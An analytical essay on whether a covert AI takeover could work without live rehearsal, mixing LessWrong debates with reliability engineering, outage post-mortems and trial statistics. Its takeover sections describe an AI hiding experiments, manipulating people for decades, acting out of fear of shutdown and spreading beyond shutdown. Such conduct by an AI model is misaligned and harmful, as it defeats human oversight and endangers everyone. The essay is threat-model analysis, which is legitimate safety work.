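# Could a covert AI takeover work the first time? Live testing, simulation and reliability

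## The argument from live testing and the question it raises

Companies that run large online services usually release a new version of their software to perhaps 1% of users first, watch for crashes and complaints, fix what broke, and then release it to more users. This lets engineers make many mistakes and still end up with a service that almost never fails. A secret plan that can run only once can't be tested this way. Conspirators who try out a coup on 1% of the country have already started the coup, and if it goes badly they won't get a second attempt.

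Since 2022 this contrast has figured in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some researchers fear that future AI systems could secretly prepare a plan, carry it out suddenly, and take control from humanity. Sceptics answer that complicated plans rarely work untested, and that nobody could test this one without revealing it. The two sides disagree largely about whether an AI could simulate the world well enough to do without live tests.

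### The terms

An *AI takeover* means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, gives the usual reason for taking the possibility seriously. An AI much more capable than people, with objectives its makers did not intend, would plausibly have an incentive to seek power over humans, because power helps with almost any objective. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build models that could defeat all of humanity combined, scaling up training on human feedback keeps producing more capable models, and safety efforts stay naive.

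Only some takeovers need secrecy. A commenter on Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* (2024) describes AIs that outcompete humans within the law and end up with almost all the wealth. These AIs would not have to rehearse in secret, so the argument from live testing does not apply to them.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that its holder could take over if it tried. Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) uses the term for the point at which AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Under this definition, an AI could have such an advantage without being sure of it, or believe it has one when it doesn't.

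A *one-shot action* is an action whose failure removes the chance to try again. *Irretrievability* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2026) points out that a project can be one-shot even when its parts are not. For example, the founders of a shoe company can redesign the shoe many times but get one try at the company.

In a *live trial*, someone runs a plan, or part of it, on the real target and observes the result, for example by writing to a real official to see how she answers. In a *simulation*, someone runs it on a model of the target, for example by asking a language model to play the official. A simulation is much safer for someone who wants to keep the plan secret. *Reliability* is the probability that a plan does what its maker intends under the conditions it actually meets, which may differ from those its maker expected.

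### The argument in numbered steps

1. Automated systems become highly reliable only through repeated live trials.
2. Simulation cannot replace those trials for a takeover.
3. People would notice a live rehearsal of a takeover and stop it.
4. So a covert takeover would be unreliable at its only attempt, and an AI that knew this would hold back, or else try and fail.

Premises 2 and 3 together mean that the planner must either test the plan live and risk discovery or leave it untested and risk failure. This choice has no established name, so we will call it the *rehearsal dilemma*.

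Nuclear strategists face a similar problem. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising a podcast interview on AI and nuclear deterrence, notes that no state can test a first strike or a malware campaign against the actual target, which makes confidence nearly impossible. Her guests expected AI to improve the attacker's capabilities but still leave near-certainty very hard to reach. In their view, even a first strike that was 95% effective would not change the stakes, presumably because the surviving weapons could still destroy the attacker's cities. The parallel is limited because an AI that decides against a takeover may expect its developers to retrain it or switch it off, so it has more to lose by waiting than a government that decides against a first strike and stays in power.

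### Where the dispute began

Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could destroy humanity, published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in June 2022. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He argued that people would have to make such a system safe on the "first critical try" because, although they could learn a good deal from weaker systems beforehand, a bad enough failure with a powerful one would leave nobody to learn from it. As an example, he imagined an AI that designs its own molecular machinery and uses it to kill everyone at once, before anybody notices the attack.

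About a week later, Nikita Sokolsky replied to Yudkowsky (EY) on the forum LessWrong in *Contra EY* (2022). Sokolsky identified an unstated assumption in the scenario, that the AI can design everything from existing human data and then carry out the plan without the trial and error that human inventors need.

Sokolsky used past inventions as a yardstick. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 fighter in 143 days, but it was improving on decades of earlier aircraft. New kinds of technology took far longer. He counted 27 years from the Wright brothers' first work to a mass-produced aeroplane, 63 from an early submarine to one that could sink a warship, and 36 from the first synthetic mRNA vaccines to one in mass production. An AI would think faster than any of these inventors and would never sleep. But until it had reliable machines of its own, it would have to rely on people to carry out its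 experiments, and he put the resulting delay at thirty years or more.

He also asked how the AI would sustain itself afterwards. The supply chain for something as simple as a pencil involves tens of millions of people, and an AI that wanted to outlast humanity would have to replace them. An AI indifferent to its own survival could skip that stage. Even then, he argued, it would have to use either means that humans already possess, in which case AI adds only somewhat to an existing danger, or new technologies, which would again require trials.

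The historical comparison is the weakest part of this argument. Commenters objected that some of the intervals include long stretches when hardly anyone was working on the problem, and that the intervals run to mass production or use in combat. An attacker might need only a few working devices. One commenter pointed out that workshops built aeroplanes by the hundred thousand within about fifteen years of the first flight, well before the date Sokolsky gives for mass manufacture. These objections suggest that thirty years is a poor estimate of how long an AI's experiments would take, though they don't show that it could do without experiments.

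Sokolsky's conclusion is milder than his title might suggest, since he thinks Yudkowsky is probably right in the long run. In his forecast, the AI spends decades persuading people to let it run complex experiments and manage their supply chains, supposedly for their own benefit, then disposes of the people once it is convinced everything is in place. The AI would therefore have decades to rehearse its takeover in plain view, with the approval of people who don't know what they are watching.

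Another LessWrong post, *We will be around in 30 years* (2022), by the user mukashi, argued against the idea that a single AI would soon kill everyone before anyone could respond. In a comment on the post, Gunnar Zarncke applied Yudkowsky's phrase to the AI, writing that it has the same problem as its makers: "It has to get it right on the first try." He argued that the AI would have to run many experiments undetected to learn enough physics. It also could not trust its existing knowledge, because its makers might have fed it false data or placed it inside a simulated world.

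### Where the premises could give way

Premise 1, the claim that high reliability comes from live trials, depends mostly on the words "highly" and "only". A payment system that failed one time in ten would be useless, but a coup with a nine in ten chance of success would tempt many plotters. So engineers might be right about what dependable software requires, and a takeover might still not need to be that dependable.

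A related argument starts from what AI developers test. *The bullseye framework*, a forum essay against the expectation of AI doom, compares an AI to the chess champion Bobby Fischer, whose conspiracy theories never hurt his chess. It argues that training removes the flaws that matter for an AI's work and leaves the rest, so an AGI should be especially flawed at things nobody meant it to do, such as conquering the planet. One reply is that developers may well train it in many of the skills a conqueror needs, such as strategic planning and getting people to do things. This seems right about the separate skills but less convincing about their combination, which no developer would knowingly let an AI practise on the real world.

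A commenter on *Contra EY* identified what may be the main crux of premise 2, the claim about simulation. An AI that could simulate physical systems perfectly would need no laboratory, but if its simulations fell below some high threshold of accuracy, it would need people to run experiments for it at human speed. Sokolsky and others doubt that any computer could do the calculations both exactly and fast enough. Their critics reply that an AI could choose designs that are easy to predict. But a takeover plan also has to work on governments, companies and armies, which, unlike molecules, can change their behaviour when they notice something odd.

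For people to notice and stop a live rehearsal (premise 3), someone has to see the trial, recognise it as part of something larger, and then manage to stop the AI behind it. Critics have disputed each of these steps. One commenter on Sokolsky's post imagined an ideal experiment that takes five seconds on somebody's hacked household gadget, where nobody would see it. Another suggested experiments that look innocent and greatly benefit people, which is close to Sokolsky's own forecast. A third proposed small social experiments on strangers online, where a failure would do the AI almost no harm. Under mukashi's post, a commenter argued that discovery would not matter once the AI had spread too widely for anyone to shut it down.

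These replies work better for parts of a plan than for the whole. An AI could perhaps learn secretly how one person responds to one kind of message, but it could not learn how a government responds to losing power until the government had started to lose it.

### Impossible, likely to fail, or unlikely to be tried

People who use the argument tend to slide between three conclusions, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

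The boldest claim is that a covert takeover is impossible. The numbered argument does not support this, since an untested plan can still work. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, one commenter remarked that attack and defence are both one-shot in war, yet one side often wins. Germany had one attempt at its 1940 invasion of France, and it succeeded. Comments by mukashi show how easily a modest claim becomes a sweeping one. In one place he calls it impossible to build and deploy the necessary weapons without raising alarms and "at risk close to zero", which is a claim about certainty. Elsewhere in the same thread he writes that an AI could not, even in theory, kill all humans. The first claim may well be true, but it does not support the second.

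A more defensible conclusion is that a covert takeover is less likely to succeed than it would be after live trials. How much less likely matters, and so does the number of AIs. Someone on the same thread took mukashi's "very moderate chance" to mean 5 or 10%, and pointed out that if enough AIs tried, one would probably succeed. If each attempt had a 5% chance and the attempts were independent, fourteen of them would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. The attempts probably wouldn't be independent, because the first failure would alert people and make the next attempt harder, and AIs that resemble one another might share the same blind spots. Still, the probable failure of one plan doesn't imply that all such plans will fail.

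The remaining possibility is that an AI would be less likely to try. This depends on what the AI wants and believes as well as on the plan. Carlsmith counts an AI as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover. He observes that the classic case for worry assumes an AI that could succeed very easily and by many routes, so even a slight preference for ruling the world would be enough to make it try. If the probability of success is well below 100%, the AI has to consider how bad it would find a failed attempt, and how much it would prefer a successful one to the best peaceful alternative. An AI with a comfortable alternative might decline a gamble that an AI facing shutdown would accept.

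Holding back need not be permanent, either. In Sokolsky's forecast the AI holds back for decades and then acts.

A takeover can also be likely to succeed but unlikely to be attempted, or the reverse, because engineers use live trials both to find faults and to measure how reliable the repaired system is. Without trials, an AI might have a plan that would work 95% of the time but no grounds for putting its chance of success above 50%. When a commenter on his post insisted that a superhuman AI would find people easy to manipulate, Sokolsky replied, "But how will the AI get that confidence without trial & error?" A cautious AI without a good answer would wait, but one that trusted its simulations too much would go ahead.

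## How live trials make software dependable

Most failures of large online services begin with a change to the service. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guide to running such services, attributes the majority of Google's incidents to new program versions and settings. Some changes are needed to fix faults or close security holes, so engineers keep making changes but release them gradually.

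### A canary release, step by step

In a *canary release*, engineers apply a change to a small part of a live service and compare that part with the rest before going further. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried underground, which succumbed to dangerous gas before people did. In a *staged rollout*, engineers extend the change to a growing share of users and check it at each step. The first step is usually a canary release.

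The engineers first choose the subset, which has to be large enough, and run for long enough, to resemble the whole service. A canary that runs only at a quiet hour will probably miss faults that appear under heavy load. The engineers also keep a control group on the old version over the same period. Google advises against comparing the service before and after the change, because people use a service differently on a Sunday and a Monday, and the comparison can't separate that difference from the effect of the change.

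They then decide what to measure. Failed requests and slow responses are good choices because users notice both, whereas processor use can rise for harmless reasons. Google recommends a dozen measurements at most. If the limits are too strict, good releases fail the comparison and staff start to ignore it.

Finally, they compare the two groups. If the canary does about as well as the control, the engineers extend the change to more users. If it does worse, they roll the change back, restoring the previous version.

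In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of the requests it receives. If the company gives it 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01). Limiting its traffic protects users, but it also makes the fault hard to spot in the figures for the whole service, where a 1% error rate may look like normal variation. Engineers therefore need separate figures for the canary and the control.

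How soon a fault shows depends on the traffic and on how often the fault strikes. Suppose the service receives *r* requests a second, the canary gets a share *s* of them, and the fault breaks a fraction *p* of the requests it meets. The canary then produces *r* × *s* × *p* failures a second on average, and the average wait for the first failure is 1/(*rsp*) seconds. For a service with 1,000 requests a second, this gives:

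| Requests that the fault breaks | Average wait with a 1% canary | Average wait with a full release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | half a second | 5 milliseconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 1 in 10 million | 12 days | 3 hours |

Real waits are longer, because the old version also fails now and then, so one failure doesn't show that the new version is worse. If the engineers need ten minutes to notice and undo a version that fails 20% of requests, a full release causes 120,000 failed requests and a 1% canary causes 1,200.

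A coup need not be as dependable as a payment system, so a plotter could ignore the rarest faults in the table. But the common faults would ruin a single attempt. Even a few live trials would expose many of them, so a plan with no trials would be much less dependable.

Small trials can also miss faults whose failures grow faster than traffic. Google's *Testing for Reliability* calls a canary "structured user acceptance" rather than a test, and warns that it doesn't always catch new faults. Most faults are what Google calls first-order, meaning the code is broken and failures rise in proportion to traffic. In a second-order fault, one user's request damages data that another user's request later reads. If both requests have to reach the new version, failures grow with the square of its traffic. A canary that gets 1% of traffic then produces about one ten-thousandth of the failures of a full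 release, instead of one hundredth.

Engineers can estimate the order of a fault during a rollout. Suppose the new version's traffic grows exponentially, multiplying by *e* (about 2.72) in every period *K*. The rate *R* at which reports of a fault of order *U* arrive then multiplies by *e^U* in every period *K*. The total number of reports so far is *C* = *RK*/*U*, so *U* = *RK*/*C*. If *K* is one hour and there have been 60 reports so far, 60 new reports an hour point to a first-order fault, and 120 an hour to a second-order one.

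A plan that involves people probably has many faults of the second kind. A message that works on one official might fail once two officials discuss it, and testing it on one official at a time would never reveal this.

### What a test environment leaves out

Before a canary release, engineers normally try the change in a staging environment, a private copy of the service that no customers use. This is a kind of simulation, and the engineers have advantages that an AI plotting a takeover would lack. They built the service they are copying, they can inspect every part of it, and they meet no resistance when they copy it.

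Even so, artificial requests can exercise nearly every line of code in the copy without reproducing the state of a service that people have been using for months, such as the contents of its temporary stores. Some tests are unsafe to run at all. Google gives the example of sending artificial traffic to a billing system, which might then charge real credit cards. Engineers can instead copy real requests to the test system and throw away its answers. But if the test system shares a temporary store with the live one, the copied requests change the speeds engineers are trying to measure.

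Other faults arise only between services. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, describe two at Netflix. In one, an overloaded server slowed down while another program kept adding requests to a queue with no size limit, until that program ran out of memory and failed. In the other, a cache stored a temporary error and returned it to everyone who later made the same request. Faults like these depend on load and timing, so programs that pass their own tests can still fail in combination. According to the paper, Netflix can't reproduce its whole system for testing, and its engineers would want live experiments even if they could, because artificial users never behave quite like real ones.

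Equipment outside a company has quirks that no one inside would think to reproduce in a test. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, accidentally changed the order of the records in its answers to address lookups. Some programs elsewhere on the internet depended on the old order, and their lookups stopped working.

### Chaos engineering at Netflix

A service can also fail when nobody has changed it, because a machine breaks down or a network slows down. Engineers write code to cope with such events, but that code seldom runs, so they have little reason to trust it. In *chaos engineering*, they cause controlled failures in a live system to learn whether it withstands them. Netflix started with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, when staff can respond. According to Basiri and colleagues, all Netflix engineers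 now routinely design their services to survive the loss of a machine.

Each experiment starts from the *steady state*, a measurement that shows whether the whole system is working normally. Netflix uses the number of videos that customers start each second, which rises and falls predictably over the day. The engineers might then hypothesize that a failure in the service that remembers where viewers stopped watching won't affect this number. They cause that failure for some users to try to disprove the hypothesis.

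*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company's automated platform handles this example. The platform randomly picks 1% of users for the experiment and another 1% for the control group. It sends each group to its own two servers, compared with 180 for the full service. It then makes every request to the bookmark service fail for the experiment group, and counts successful and failed video starts in both groups, updating the counts every second.

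Several limits keep the harm small. The platform stops an experiment early if customers suffer too much, and it runs experiments only on weekdays between nine and five. Together, the experiments running at any one time may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any of the company's three regions.

The experiments found several services with the wrong time limits for slow replies. They also showed that some services were more essential to the business than their owners had intended. In one experiment, engineers delayed a service by about 900 milliseconds. Waiting requests occupied every available worker, and for a while the system stopped trying the service and gave all the affected users a default answer. A shorter time limit fixed the problem. The paper doesn't compare Netflix's outages before and after the programme, so it is good evidence that live experiments find weaknesses, but weaker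 evidence of how much they improve reliability.

The paper also describes what the experiments missed. In one experiment, a service returned errors and the rest of the system coped. Netflix later had an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them, a kind of failure the tool could not imitate. The experiments could also miss faults on rare devices, because a fault that stops every viewer with one unusual brand of television hardly changes the total number of video starts. Live trials seem to test a system only against failures that someone has thought of and knows how to cause.

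Not everyone who practises chaos engineering does it live. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on the subject, found surprisingly few sources that discuss experiments on systems in use, although such experiments are one of the method's founding principles. Netflix itself only imitates the largest failure it prepares for, the loss of one of Amazon's regional groups of data centres. It cannot switch a region off, so about once a month its engineers act as if one had failed, redirect real customers to the other regions and watch what happens.

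### Changes that went everywhere at once

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike updated the program that protects its customers' Windows computers, and millions of them crashed. Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) puts the number at over 8.5 million, while TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* says more than 8 million.

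The update contained only patterns for recognising attacks, with no new program code. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of this type of pattern listed 21 fields, but the security program supplied only 20 values. The mismatch was harmless as long as the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, because the program then never read a 21st value. One of the new patterns required a specific value in that field, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

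This type of pattern had passed many tests. The company had run a fixed set of twelve automated tests, all with a wildcard in the 21st field, and a stress test with a pattern that matched everything. Its validator, a program that checks each update before release, approved the new patterns because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values. Several earlier updates of the same type had run on customers' computers without trouble, but they too used wildcards, so this live use was misleading for the same reason as the laboratory tests.

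CrowdStrike had no staged rollout for these updates and has since added one. The file would crash almost any computer that received it, so releasing it to a few hundred machines first would very probably have exposed the fault within minutes. When the company builds the program, it now also checks automatically that the number of fields matches the number of values. This check would have caught the fault before the update reached any customer's computer.

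Cloudflare made a similar mistake on 18 November 2025. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that the company regularly sends every machine in its network a file that helps distinguish automated visitors from people. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries and doubled its size. The program that reads the file usually handled about 60 entries, and it failed when the file exceeded its limit of 200. Most traffic was flowing normally again about three hours after the first errors.

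A gradual rollout made this fault harder to find. Cloudflare was updating its database cluster in stages, and the cluster produced a new file every five minutes. The file was bad only when it came from an updated part of the cluster, so the whole network kept failing and recovering. The engineers at first suspected an attack, and became more suspicious when the company's status page, which runs on separate equipment, went down by coincidence. Cloudflare had rolled out the database change gradually, but it sent each new file to the whole network at once.

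The next outage came on 5 December. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers were gradually raising a memory limit to protect customers from a newly disclosed weakness in popular web software. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit, so they turned it off using a separate system that sends settings to every server within seconds. This triggered an error that had gone unnoticed in the code for many years because nobody had used the off switch on that kind of rule. For roughly 25 minutes, the outage affected about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles.

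Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan that followed, acknowledges that the company released new software more carefully than changes to settings. New software went first to employees, then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those on free plans, and the system could automatically undo a bad release. Changes to settings had none of these safeguards. In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that most of its internal changes to settings now go out in stages too, with automatic rollback. If a new file is unreadable, the machines keep using the last one that worked. The company expects that a repeat of the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before its systems detected it.

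Before that work was finished, it caused an outage of its own. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how engineers were replacing a risky manual procedure with an automatic task that would remove customers' internet addresses on request. The task was supposed to fetch only the addresses awaiting deletion, but a badly formed query returned all the addresses, and the task began deleting them. It worked through the list a piece at a time, so an engineer was able to stop it after it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare. The company had matched its staging data to the real data as closely as it could, but its tests had never covered a task that changed customers' data without a customer asking. Most of the six-hour outage was spent on repairs, because stopping the task didn't restore what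 it had deleted.

In 2024 and in both of the 2025 cases, the companies sent changes everywhere at once because attackers change their methods quickly and a slow rollout leaves most customers unprotected. Someone planning a covert takeover would be under even more pressure to act everywhere at once, because every hour between the first move and the last gives people time to respond. These outages suggest what can happen when competent engineers under that pressure skip the stages of a rollout, even in systems they built themselves. We can't tell from them how often skipping the stages causes an outage, because companies don't write post-mortems about instant updates that work.

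### Reliability by proof

Premise 1 of the argument claims that automated systems become highly reliable *only* through repeated live trials. CrowdStrike's new check on the number of fields is a small counterexample, and Cloudflare's use of Rust is a somewhat bigger one. Cloudflare's December error was in Lua code, and Lua lets a program look for an object that doesn't exist. The error did not occur in Cloudflare's rewrite of the same function in Rust, a language that checks for many such mistakes before a program runs. But Rust did not prevent the November failure, in which Rust code stopped when it met an unexpected result, as its programmer had instructed.

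*Formal verification* goes much further than testing, which covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Practitioners write down exactly what a program should do, then construct a mathematical proof that it does this for every possible input. A computer checks the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which controls how other programs use a computer's memory and processor. Gerwin Klein and colleagues described its proof in *seL4* (2009). Testing and early use had turned up 16 faults in the code, and work on the proof revealed another 144. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved that its central stages preserve the meaning of the code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested a range of compilers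 with randomly generated programs and found errors in every one. They found some in the unproved parts of CompCert, but about six years of processor time turned up no wrong translations in the parts that the proof covered.

These results show that live trials are not the only way to make software dependable. Before anyone had to depend on some programs, developers used proof to remove faults that years of ordinary use might not have revealed.

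A proof still rests on assumptions, which matter a great deal for a takeover. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, some hand-written machine-level code and the processor all worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, but still assumed that the processor worked correctly. One of the CompCert errors came from a faulty assumption about a processor, whose mathematical description omitted a limit on the size of a number that an instruction could hold.

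The other assumption is that the specification describes what people want. CrowdStrike's validator checked the new patterns against their definition, and they matched, but the definition was wrong about the program. Basiri and colleagues argue that nobody can write a complete specification for a service as large as Netflix, because there are too many possible inputs and too many ways for users and machines to behave.

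A more accurate premise would be that high reliability takes either live trials or a proof whose assumptions are true, and usually some of both. The assumptions need evidence too, although a planner wouldn't have to gather all of it. The makers of seL4 could rely on processors that other people had already tested in enormous numbers. An AI could likewise rely on the telephone network or a standard chip without testing them itself, and it might prove that its software would send a particular order at a particular moment. But it couldn't prove that the officer who received the order would obey it, because that would require a specification of the officer, and no one has one.

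## How many trials a given reliability takes

A planner who can't prove that a plan will work can still try it repeatedly and count the successes. Simple probability gives the number of successes needed to show a given reliability.

### The zero-failure test

If a plan works with probability *R* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *R^n*. A plan that works 90% of the time succeeds in ten straight trials about 35% of the time, so ten straight successes are weak evidence that a plan is more than 90% reliable. It succeeds in 29 straight trials less than 5% of the time, so an engineer who sees 29 successes and no failures can claim with 95% confidence that the plan is at least 90% reliable.

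To show reliability *R* with confidence *C*, the engineer needs enough trials that *R^n* is no more than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

rounded up to a whole number. Engineers call this a zero-failure test or a success run. Jose (2023), in *Deriving the Success Run Theorem*, describes it as one of the most common ways to justify a sample size in quality control.

| Reliability to show | Successes in a row for 90% confidence | Successes in a row for 95% confidence |
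|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 |
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

A canary that receives ten requests a second completes 2,995 trials in five minutes. To show that a coup works nine times in ten, a plotter would need 29 successful rehearsals, all of them hidden. One successful rehearsal shows, with 95% confidence, only that the plan works more than 5% of the time.

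Good plans will also often fail the test. A plan that works 95% of the time has only a 23% chance of 29 successes in a row. If the engineer allows one failure, supporting the same claim takes 46 trials instead of 29.

Showing that failures are rare takes many trials. Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

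All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real event. Thirty messages to the same official don't count as thirty independent trials, because she remembers the earlier ones. CrowdStrike's earlier updates didn't resemble the one that crashed computers, so no number of them could have shown that it was safe.

### Plans with many steps

If every step of a plan must work and the steps are independent, the plan's reliability is the product of the steps' reliabilities. A 30-step plan works 74% of the time if each step is 99% reliable (0.99^30), and 21% of the time if each is 95% reliable. For a 30-step plan to work 90% of the time, each step has to be about 99.65% reliable.

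According to *Multistage Rocket Optimization, Geophysics, and the Spacefaring Envelope of Habitable Super-Earths* (2026), each extra stage makes a rocket lighter at launch but adds another thing that can fail. The average number of launches per success is 1 divided by the reliability of the whole rocket. By the same formula, a plan with thirty steps that are each 95% reliable would take between four and five attempts on average, but a one-shot plan gets only one.

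The true figure can be higher or lower than the product. If all thirty steps depend on one thing, such as whether a particular secret holds, they tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, thirty steps at 95% each all succeed 95% of the time. Shared causes make backups less reliable. Three independent backups that each fail one time in ten all fail one time in a thousand, but if they share a weakness, they all fail one time in ten.

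A plan's true reliability is lower than the product of its steps' separately measured reliabilities when success at one step makes the next step harder. Suppose the first step is 99% reliable, but each completed step makes people slightly more alert and lowers the reliability of the next by half a percentage point. The last step is still 84.5% reliable, but the whole plan works about 7% of the time instead of 74%. Testing each step separately would not reveal this drop. If the steps were independent, 29 clean trials of each one would be as good evidence as 29 clean runs of the whole plan, but separate tests can't show that the steps are independent.

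### How failures improve a system

A zero-failure test measures a plan's reliability but doesn't improve it. Trials improve a plan when one fails and somebody finds and removes the cause. As *Approaches to lowering the cost of large space telescopes* (2023) puts it, "Reliability comes from failure." Engineers call this kind of improvement *reliability growth*.

The first few repairs to a program can remove most of its failures. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, reproduces the record of one program in a debugging experiment. After its programmers had removed one fault, the program still failed on 98% of inputs. Removing a second fault cut the failure rate to 11%, and removing a third cut it to 0.26%. The next three repairs together cut it only to 0.08%.

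In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, found a regular pattern in the test records of several kinds of machinery. He plotted the average failure rate so far against the total test time, using logarithmic scales for both, and the points fell close to a straight line. This means that the expected number of failures by time *t* is

*N*(*t*) = *λt*^(1 − *α*)

where *λ* sets the scale and *α* measures how fast the engineers are learning. The failure rate at time *t* is the slope of this curve, *λ*(1 − *α*)*t*^(−*α*). If *α* is zero, the failure rate never falls. If *α* is 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as much testing in total, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much. Larry Crow, of the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), later developed a statistical version. The Crow-AMSAA model treats failures as random events whose average rate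 follows Duane's curve, so engineers can attach margins of error to their estimates.

Software shows much the same pattern. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military-style command and control system under test. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total running time increased nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. This corresponds to an *α* of about 0.53. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers tend to find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and less worth finding. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

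A repair can also introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, repairs in some large systems eventually become as likely to make the program worse as better. So after a repair, the engineer needs a fresh run of successes to be confident in the new version.

The first few repairs usually help the most, so a planner who could get away with a handful of live failures might gain a lot from them.

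### The record of new rockets

Rockets are a useful test case because engineers simulate them in detail and test the parts on the ground, but the first complete trial is a real launch. If the launch fails, they lose the rocket and usually get to build another.

In *Analysis and Data*, the launch-data firm Seradata counted failures of completely new rockets from 1990 to about 2013. Half of the first flights failed, as did 30% of the second flights. Only three of the ten first flights since 2000 failed, but ten flights are too few to establish a trend. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which advises the US government on space launches, reports that seven of eleven small rockets succeeded on their first flight.

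Experience with other rockets helps. In an older count by The Space Review, an online magazine, companies launching their first rocket almost always failed at least once in their first two launches. By their third launch they failed 33% of the time, about as often as experienced companies failed on the first flight of a new rocket. Some of this apparent improvement arises because many of the companies that failed early went out of business before a third launch. Across new rockets from both kinds of company, the risk of failure stayed at least twice the overall average of 6% for the first eight launches.

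Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, found a much lower failure rate of about one in ten, with 15 failures in 151 first and second flights of American rockets between 1980 and 2017. They included only developers with at least five earlier successes, and they counted a rocket as new if it had, for instance, a different upper stage. Most of these "new" rockets were therefore variations on ones that had already flown. The gap between one in ten and one in two gives a rough idea of how much a familiar design reduces the risk of failure.

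Nine of the 15 failures involved upper-stage engines, stage separation, or separation of the fairing, the shell around the payload. These systems operate only after liftoff. NASA's usual risk models had underestimated early failures because they describe a mature rocket, after testing and flights have exposed many of its design errors. Cross and Vesely estimate that a hypothetical new rocket has a 13.4% chance of failing on its first flight, falling to 7% after one successful flight and 1.3% after ten.

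Recent launches have had similarly mixed results. Japan's H3 failed on its first flight in March 2023 and reached orbit on its second. Vulcan, from the experienced American company United Launch Alliance, succeeded on its first flight in January 2024. Spectrum, the first rocket of the German company Isar Aerospace, crashed about half a minute after its first launch in March 2025. Blue Origin's New Glenn reached orbit on its first two flights and then had a partial failure on its third, in April 2026. *New Glenn* (2026), from the small tracking site Astraveris, calculates that these three flights support a success rate of at least about 21%, with 95% confidence.

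About half of the completely new rockets in this record reached orbit on the first attempt, which counts against the claim that an untested plan can't work. The record also shows that a large risk of failure can remain after good simulation and years of work on the parts, even though rocket engineers work with well-understood physics and nobody is trying to stop the rocket.

### Reliability too high to test

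Some systems have to be far more reliable than any rocket. Aviation rules commonly require less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would fail on average once in ten billion hours, so engineers would wait about 1.14 million years for a failure if they tested one copy, or about 114,000 years if they ran ten at once. Even then, a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

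A long run without failures doesn't help as much as one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer with almost no prior knowledge of a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is then

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. After 1,000 clean hours, the observer should expect an even chance of another 1,000. To get an even chance of a billion more clean hours, the observer would first have to watch a billion.

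One shortcut engineers have tried is to extrapolate from early failures using a growth model. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to the program that initially failed on 98% of inputs. They found that its programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are harder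 than others, so even versions written separately tend to fail on the same ones.

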